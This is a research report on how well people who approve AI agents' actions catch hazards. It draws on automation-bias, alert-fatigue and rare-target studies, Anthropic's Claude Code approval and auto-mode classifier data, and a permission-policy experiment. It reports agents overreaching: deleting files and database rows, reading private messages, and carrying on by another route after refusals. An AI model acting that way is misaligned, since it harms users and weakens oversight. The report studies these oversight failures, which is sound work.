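### Accepting the machine's answer

Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment on automation bias in which 80 students used a flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

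The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges throughout, missed 0.18. These were errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. These were errors of commission, in which people do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it.

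A laboratory approver can make both kinds of error. If the agent marks the requests it considers risky, the approver may skim a hazardous request that the agent left unmarked. They may also approve a wrong volume because the agent calculated it.

The students guessed, on average, that the aid was right a little over 81 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. They already expected it to make mistakes, so warning approvers that an agent makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A laboratory could similarly have fewer mistakes overall while its staff miss more of the agent's mistakes.

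Skitka also tested whether people dismiss contrary evidence after seeing it or never look at it. In an imagined emergency, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine was on fire. The experimenters told 70 students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually chose the more reliable source, which suggests that participants in the simulator had not checked the gauges. Choosing between two stated probabilities is easier than flying, but the result is encouraging for laboratories because putting evidence in front of approvers is easier than changing whom they trust.

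Experts also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

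### Watching the machine while doing other work

An approver may become complacent even without bad advice, because they are attending to something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to monitor an automated system for failures while they did other simulated flight tasks. Participants detected about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

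Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Few laboratories will employ someone only to read an agent's requests, so the approver will usually be a scientist who reads them between their own experiments. People monitored badly when they divided their attention this way. Months of steady work by the agent make the problem worse, because nothing has happened to draw the scientist's attention back.

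### Seeing the same request again

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. The problem is well known in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, reports that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of such warnings. Many warnings are irrelevant to the patient, so the override rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

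Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload by itself had no detectable effect, and clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

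If the same is true in laboratories, repetition contributes more than a busy day to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many mostly harmless requests. A scientist who approves 40 nearly identical laser adjustments may read the last one less carefully than they would read the last of 40 varied requests. They could then approve a 41st request that looks the same but moves the beam towards a detector it could destroy.

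### Missing hazards because they are rare

People can also miss a hazard when no machine is advising them and they have no other task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

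People can miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the four hazards in the laboratory example are all different, each kind appears once in 2,000 requests, or 0.05 per cent of the time, so the assumption that the approver stops 70 per cent of them may be too high.

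Signal detection theory is the usual mathematical account of such decisions. It separates a person's ability to tell targets from other things, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence they require before they report a target, called the criterion. Let H be the share of targets that the person reports and F the share of harmless items that they wrongly report. Then:

- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
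- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and a higher c means that the person demands more evidence.

The approver in the example stops 70 per cent of hazards and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe requests, so d′ is 2.58 and c is 0.76. Suppose that after months of safe requests c rises to 1.29, while the approver's ability to recognise a hazard stays the same. The approver would then stop only 50 per cent of hazards and wrongly refuse 0.5 per cent of safe requests.

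| In a year of 2,000 requests | c = 0.76 | c = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards stopped, out of 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Safe requests wrongly refused | 40 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 41 | 12 |

The laboratory now misses two hazards a year instead of 1.2, even though the approver makes far fewer mistakes in total. Colleagues whose experiments the approver used to hold up will certainly see an improvement.

This is roughly what happens in experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criteria rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The analysis also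 had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory software might have the same effect on approvers if it reported each safe outcome immediately after an approved run.

Without feedback, people can instead start to flag too much. In some classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who saw fewer examples of a category began to count milder cases as belonging to it. An approver who never learns the outcomes of their decisions might similarly start refusing harmless requests. In more realistic search tasks, withholding feedback usually removed the bias towards reporting nothing but did not reliably create a bias towards reporting too much.

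Some evidence also suggests that the rare-target effect can be reduced and does not always occur. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. An approver may well notice an obvious hazard even if it is rare.

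### Advice from language models

The aids in these older experiments gave a short instruction or rating. A language model can also give reasons and cite sources, which might make its errors easier to spot or more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

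Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the assistant, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

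The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the apparently well-supported answers may also have addressed harder questions. The result is still a concern for laboratory sign-off because an agent can attach a real protocol to almost any request. The approver may see that the protocol exists without noticing that it was written for a different organism.

The older finding that wrong advice leads capable people to give up correct answers therefore still holds. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another randomised study that found significant automation bias among physicians using a language model. But the physicians in Chanda's study kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases, and they were more likely to give it up when they thought they had a reason.

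In practice, people may copy less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some physicians had the chatbot's assessments and others did not. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups' notes apart. The classifier did little better than chance, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the assessments. The comparison did not show how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

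People also reject good advice. In Chanda's study, physicians did not adopt the assistant's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the assistant was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians improved with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

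A laboratory approver who distrusts the agent will refuse safe requests, which can waste perishable material. Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore a system altogether, so approvers may stop heeding an agent that marks every request as risky.

### Pressure to approve

Rubber-stamping, or approving without examining what is approved, also has social causes. The evidence on the most obvious one, time pressure, is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), wrong advice made an expert abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not change how often people followed wrong advice, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

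People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received advice written entirely by people, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. An approver may therefore defer to the professor who set the agent's goal as readily as to the agent. A junior technician has an additional reason to find nothing wrong with the experiment, because rejecting it would mean refusing the professor.

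Blame can make it sensible for an approver to approve requests carelessly. Suppose the approver thinks a request has a 10 per cent chance of being hazardous. An accident would do the laboratory 100 units of harm, and a needless refusal would do 1 unit. The expected harm is then 10 units from approving and 0.9 from refusing, so refusing is better for the laboratory.

The approver's personal losses may be different. A delayed scientist will complain the next morning, so the approver bears the full unit of loss for a needless refusal. After an accident, they would share the blame with the user, the agent's developer and whoever wrote the interlocks, and might bear only 5 units. Their expected loss is then 0.5 units if they approve and still 0.9 if they refuse. They would do better to approve unless they expected to bear more than 9 units of blame for an accident.

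These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above tested how laboratories assign blame. But some evidence suggests that people look harder for a rare target when they are rewarded for finding it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

### Which remedies helped?

Simply telling people to check did not work. Skitka repeated the flight task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students told that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, and those who also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Only the third group's reduction was statistically reliable, and it did not extend to errors of omission. Half of the students also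 saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect.

Approval software that relies on a tick box reading "I have checked this request" may not make approvers look closely. Explaining to approvers how people go wrong is better, but it will not make them notice what the agent has left out.

The evidence on accountability is also mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so this doesn't show that a laboratory can make approvers more careful by putting their names on a form. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, so an approver's honest account of what they checked may still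 be wrong.

A stronger measure is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. This reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But the physicians in Chanda's study and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all committed to an answer first, and some still gave up correct ones. In a laboratory, an approver could calculate the volume for one well before opening the agent's figure. That would probably have exposed GPT-5's unit error, but nobody could do it for every well on every plate.

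Explanations from an AI can increase misplaced trust. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* finds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, a photograph of the label on a tube is more useful to an approver than a paragraph on why a culture is harmless, if checking the paragraph would take a day of reading.

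These remedies mostly address automation bias, and the rare-target effect has proved harder to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the picture in two. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, though Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced it. An approval button that stays grey for ten seconds might therefore help a little with hasty decisions.

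Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to search for a T among 12 similar shapes. The target appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with more frequent targets and told people afterwards whether they had missed one, people found more targets in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed rare. It made no difference whether the extra trials came in one block or at intervals.

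A serious limitation of planted targets is that they may help people find only the kinds of target that are planted. In a second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking suggested that people paid more attention to the features of the planted letter but did not search more thoroughly in general. Airports already use a similar system, which projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a laboratory planted requests with wrong units, its approvers would probably become good at finding wrong units, but they might be no more likely to notice an unexpected delivery address.

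Other ways of making targets seem more common also have drawbacks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which false reports of missed targets improved detection, and one in which exaggerated reports made people too ready to see cancer in mammograms. A laboratory that deceived its approvers in this way would get more needless refusals and would lose their trust as soon as they compared what they had been told.

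### Changing what the approver sees

Most of these experiments had people search pictures or watch gauges rather than read requests, so their percentages don't transfer directly to approvers. But the experiments suggest that changing the requests an approver sees is easier than training the approver to stay alert.

The earlier calculation, in which reliable rules cleared 1,800 safe requests automatically, assumed that the approver would still stop 70 per cent of the hazards among the remaining 200. The approver might well do better, because hazards would make up 2 per cent of the requests instead of 0.2 per cent, and there would be fewer near-identical requests to get used to. A scientist could also set aside an uninterrupted half-hour each week to read the remaining requests.

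Having software screen requests first would not protect the approver from automation bias, and might make it worse. An approver who knows that software has already examined the requests may assume it caught anything dangerous. But if approvers think the rules cleared the safe requests and left only the doubtful ones, they have a reason to look closely. The laboratory should therefore tell approvers exactly what the rules check, so that they don't assume a request is safe because it reached them.

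## How well do people review AI agents' actions?

Most direct measurements of how people review an agent's actions come from software work, because coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have millions of users. Many of these measurements concern a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. In August 2026, it reported a figure of 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

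Anthropic took the August figure as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex. That may be true, but the company also wrote that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Neither article explains how the company counted, so the two figures don't show that users became less careful between March and August.

### Approval rate and detection rate

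The earlier laboratory example shows how little we can learn from an approval rate. An agent makes 2,000 requests a year, and 4 of them are hazardous. Here are three possible approvers.

| Approver | Hazards stopped, out of 4 | Safe requests refused, out of 1,996 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 4 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Stops 70% of hazards and refuses 2% of safe requests | 2.8 | 40 | 97.9% |
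| Refuses 3% of requests at random, without reading any | 0.1 | 60 | 97.0% |

The approval rate is highest for the perfect approver and lowest for the one who reads nothing. In general, the approval rate is 1 − [πH + (1 − π)F], where π is the share of requests that are hazardous, H is the share of hazardous requests that the approver refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that the approver refuses. In this example π is 0.002, so stopping all hazards instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that ordinary variation in F would hide.

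H, the detection rate on known hazards, would reveal carelessness. Calculating it requires knowing which requests were hazardous, and the easiest way to know is to plant some. Researchers also have to report F, because an approver who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a conventional approval prompt. People using the prompt approved 91.7 per cent of harmless requests and 55 per cent of unsafe ones.

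Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This suggests that they read some of what they approve, but it doesn't show how often they catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

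The approval rate also leaves out actions taken without a request for approval. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed approval or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic has also measured a detection rate. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

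Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that judges each proposed action, replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
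| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to know how far the result applies outside the study. The testers had no files of their own to protect and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

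The article does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge whether the danger would have been as clear to a tester as it was to whoever chose the commands. It describes the classifier as targeting actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands came from those categories, the classifier was tested on the kinds of action it was meant to catch.

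Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so it is impossible to tell whether they failed to recognise danger, were reluctant to refuse, or both. To estimate this roughly, suppose they refused 3 per cent of safe commands, the same rate at which Claude Code's users refuse all requests. Their sensitivity, d′, would then be about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the approver who stops 70 per cent of hazards. On that assumption, the testers were both poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and reluctant to refuse.

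The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Habituation could explain the fall, but so could differences between the testers. The article doesn't state that the timing of the commands was random, and people who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because about five in six missed the command even when it came early.

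The classifier did worse in an earlier test, when Anthropic ran a previous version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17 per cent of them. Employees had refused some of the 52 themselves, so people do catch some actions of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat an instruction to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In ordinary use by employees, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions.

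Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published the August figures a week before it made auto mode the default on several of its plans, and the article reporting them also promotes the mode as a way to get more work done. Anthropic says business teams that adopted the mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. A vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study, built the classifier and wrote up the results.

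In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the main conclusion plausible. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

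Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, and users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in what they asked the agent to do.

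Despite these results, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such changes are the closest software equivalent of a severe and irreversible laboratory action. People may well review them more carefully than paid testers review routine commands, but the study did not test that.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Members of the public did considerably better in an experiment with everyday tasks than Anthropic's testers had. Yan (2026) analysed decisions by 113 people without professional software backgrounds in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan registered the main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable one afterwards. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and getting to the airport.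 Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

Participants used one of three permission systems:

- they approved or refused every action as it came up;
- an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to them;
- they wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

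The model in the second system approved eight necessary actions and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participant. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when software approves a bad action without asking anyone.

| Permission system | Participants | Overreach approved, when the participant was asked | All overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
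| Screening by a model | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

The 66.8 per cent in the third column comes from a different selection of people and actions from the other two figures. People who wrote rules saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules sent back to them. Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 overreaching actions, perhaps the ones they would have been most likely to refuse. The figure therefore doesn't establish that writing rules makes people careless, and Yan warns that it doesn't show what caused the approvals.

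The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts all seven actions for everyone. After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference between the rules and screening by a model was smaller and was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. The result was similar among the 94 people from the randomised stage. The systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate which difference mattered.

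Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant usually asked for their approval, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this system, people had personally approved 133. A laboratory that lets its scientists set the limits for an agent could get the same result if the scientists also choose "ask" for most of their rules.

Not every approval of overreach was a mistake. When participants had to approve every action, 88 per cent allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Someone who approves unrequested travel insurance for $12 may want it. Other approvals are harder to explain. Participants who wrote rules approved 24 of 56 requests for actions like ones they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their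 minds or not looked closely.

People who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Their detection rate was much higher than in Anthropic's study, perhaps partly because the descriptions were simple and named the recipient or the amount of money. Overreach was also common, at 7 actions in 18, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. A laboratory approver whose agent seldom errs would not have that advantage.

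Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, including the one that blocked the least overreach. Such reports are therefore poor evidence that approvers are actually in control.

### What programmers report

Programmers' own accounts of their habits suggest more care than the testers showed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Among those 107:

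- 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6 per cent said they skim them;
- 20.6 per cent said they approve by default;
- 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

These answers overlap, because one person can read some requests and skim others. Most respondents (76.6 per cent) said they checked riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges, more carefully. If they do, an approver who skims routine requests could still be reliable on the important ones. But most testers in Anthropic's study approved the planted commands, which were meant to be clearly dangerous.

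The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers suspect that it underestimates the share of people who had become less careful. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions but a much smaller share said they read requests carefully. The volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and social media, may have stronger views on the subject than most programmers.

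The interviews show some of the pressures behind quick approval. One programmer said that when they had to deliver something in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another reads and approves each request manually and finds it exhausting. Once, after this programmer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the programmer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. In a laboratory, an approver who refuses one way of disposing of a culture has the same problem if the agent can propose another.

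### When approval fails to prevent damage

Reports of damage show how review fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its work.

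They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often by turning on a setting that stops the software from asking. In 31, the request for approval hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. Some cases involved both problems.

Uninformative requests are still a serious problem, because careful reading doesn't help with them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script. Similarly, an approver who sees only "run protocol 12" on a liquid handler can't tell from the request what steps the machine will carry out.

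In 40 per cent of the reports that stated whether recovery was possible, the user could not fully recover what was lost. One user had turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

These reports cannot show the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. They also cannot show how often human review works, because a programmer who refuses a destructive command has nothing to complain about and is unlikely to file a report.

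### What may differ in a laboratory

Laboratory approvers could face far fewer requests. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI-directed chemistry campaign at the University of Toronto that raised a reaction's yield from 30 to 59 per cent in 23 experiments over five days. Someone approving each experiment would have seen fewer than five requests a day. At that rate, they would have reached 50 requests after about 11 days. Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty by their 50th request. It is unknown whether a night's sleep between requests keeps an approver attentive, but it seems likely to help. The advantage disappears if the laboratory requires approval for each instrument command, since a single AutoDNA run had more than 11,000 operations.

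Laboratory approvers could also know more about the actions they review than the participants in these studies did. Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, and Anthropic's testers worked on unfamiliar code. A chemist reviewing reactions in their own field should recognise more hazards than either group. But the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also working in their own field, so expert approvers will still need to look at the evidence.

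In a laboratory, some of that evidence is physical. A programmer often has only the text of a command, while a laboratory approver can look at the label on a tube, check how much liquid is in the waste tank or see whether a container is sealed. This could be the most useful difference, because the approver gets information that doesn't come from the agent. But the approver has to be in the room or have a good camera. A scientist who approves a request on their phone from home may see no more than the programmer does.

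Mistakes in software are also often easier to undo. Programmers often keep earlier versions of their files, so they can approve an edit and check it later. A scientist who knows that a tube holds the last of a sample has a much better reason to read the proposed action carefully before approving it. None of the software studies measures how much better people perform when a mistake would be permanent.

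No study appears to have measured how well the people who approve laboratory agents' actions detect hazards, at least in the computer science literature. In the campaign that *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes, three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and agreed with it. The team then made a pure sample of the dye, which confirmed the result. This was a good test of the agent's chemistry, but it did not test whether the researcher who had approved the campaign could find a fault in the plan, because nobody had planted one.

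Fewer requests would also make a laboratory's detection rate harder to measure. If an approver stopped 7 of 10 planted hazards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. If the approver stopped 35 of 50, the range would be 56 to 81 per cent. A laboratory that planted ten hazards a year would need five years to reach 50, and by then the approver and the agent would probably have changed. Several laboratories could reach 50 sooner by planting the same hazards and pooling their results.

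## How much does a second approver add?

If an approver missed too many planted hazards, a laboratory could add a second approver and require both to agree. How much this helps depends on whether the laboratory is worried about sabotage or mistakes, and on whether the two approvers tend to miss the same hazards.

### Sabotage and mistakes call for different partners

A second approver prevents a malicious insider from releasing the instrument alone. The insider has to recruit a colleague, deceive one or steal a password. A second approver also gives the laboratory another chance to notice a hazard if the first approver overlooks it.

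In a hypothetical laboratory, ten insiders can approve requests, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. If one signature is enough, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one of the ten could release something dangerous alone. If the laboratory requires two signatures, at least two of the ten have to be malicious, and the chance of that is about 0.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that one person being malicious doesn't make it more likely that another is, so the 0.4 per cent figure is too low if a malicious insider can get an accomplice hired.

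It also assumes that an honest partner would recognise sabotage. If the partner can't tell one culture from another, a malicious biologist doesn't need an accomplice. The partner has to know enough to be hard to fool, and needs to see who made the request and where the product would go. They should not owe the first approver a job or a favour. A first approver who can choose the second signer could pick the most trusting colleague.

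Loyalty between approvers matters less for catching mistakes than for catching sabotage. Two close friends can make an excellent pair if they notice different things. A second biochemist who reads the same screen as the first may add less than a technician who reads the label on the tube. Ideally, the second approver doesn't know the first one's decision, which could influence them. But an approver watching for sabotage may want to know exactly what the first one did.

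A two-person rule requires enough staff. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a small guard force may not have enough people to apply one to critical tasks. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A laboratory with only two qualified approvers has to stop its riskiest work whenever one of them is on holiday.

### When both approvers miss the same hazard

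How much a second approver reduces error depends on how often both approvers miss the same hazards. If each misses 30 per cent of hazards, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The usual argument for a second approver starts from this calculation, but people who work together often miss the same things, so the real figure is often higher. Dependence is the degree to which one approver's failure makes the other's more likely.

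Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way to allow for it, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued as a draft and completed in 1983. The method has five levels of dependence. If N is the second person's ordinary failure rate, their failure rate once the first person has failed is:

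- zero dependence: N;
- low: (1 + 19N)/20;
- moderate: (1 + 6N)/7;
- high: (1 + N)/2;
- complete: 1.

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, which gets a weight of one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate and one half at high. The table applies the formulas to the laboratory whose agent makes 2,000 requests a year, 4 of them hazardous, with approvers who each miss 30 per cent of hazards.

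| Dependence | Second approver misses, if the first has missed | Both miss | Hazards approved, out of 4 | Chance that at least one gets through in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver only | – | 30% | 1.2 | 76% |
| Zero | 30% | 9% | 0.36 | 31% |
| Low | 33.5% | 10% | 0.40 | 35% |
| Moderate | 40% | 12% | 0.48 | 40% |
| High | 65% | 19.5% | 0.78 | 58% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 1.2 | 76% |

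Low or moderate dependence between the two approvers removes little of the benefit of adding the second, but high dependence removes half of it. Even two fully independent approvers would let a hazard through in almost one year in three.

The second approver also refuses some safe requests. One approver who wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them turns down about 40 a year. If either of two such approvers, judging independently, can veto a request, the total rises to about 79. It would be lower if both tended to refuse the same requests, but never below 40.

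At five minutes a request, a second approver adds 167 hours of reading a year. That is about 200 hours for each additional hazard stopped if the two approvers are independent and about 400 if their dependence is high, compared with 60 for the first approver.

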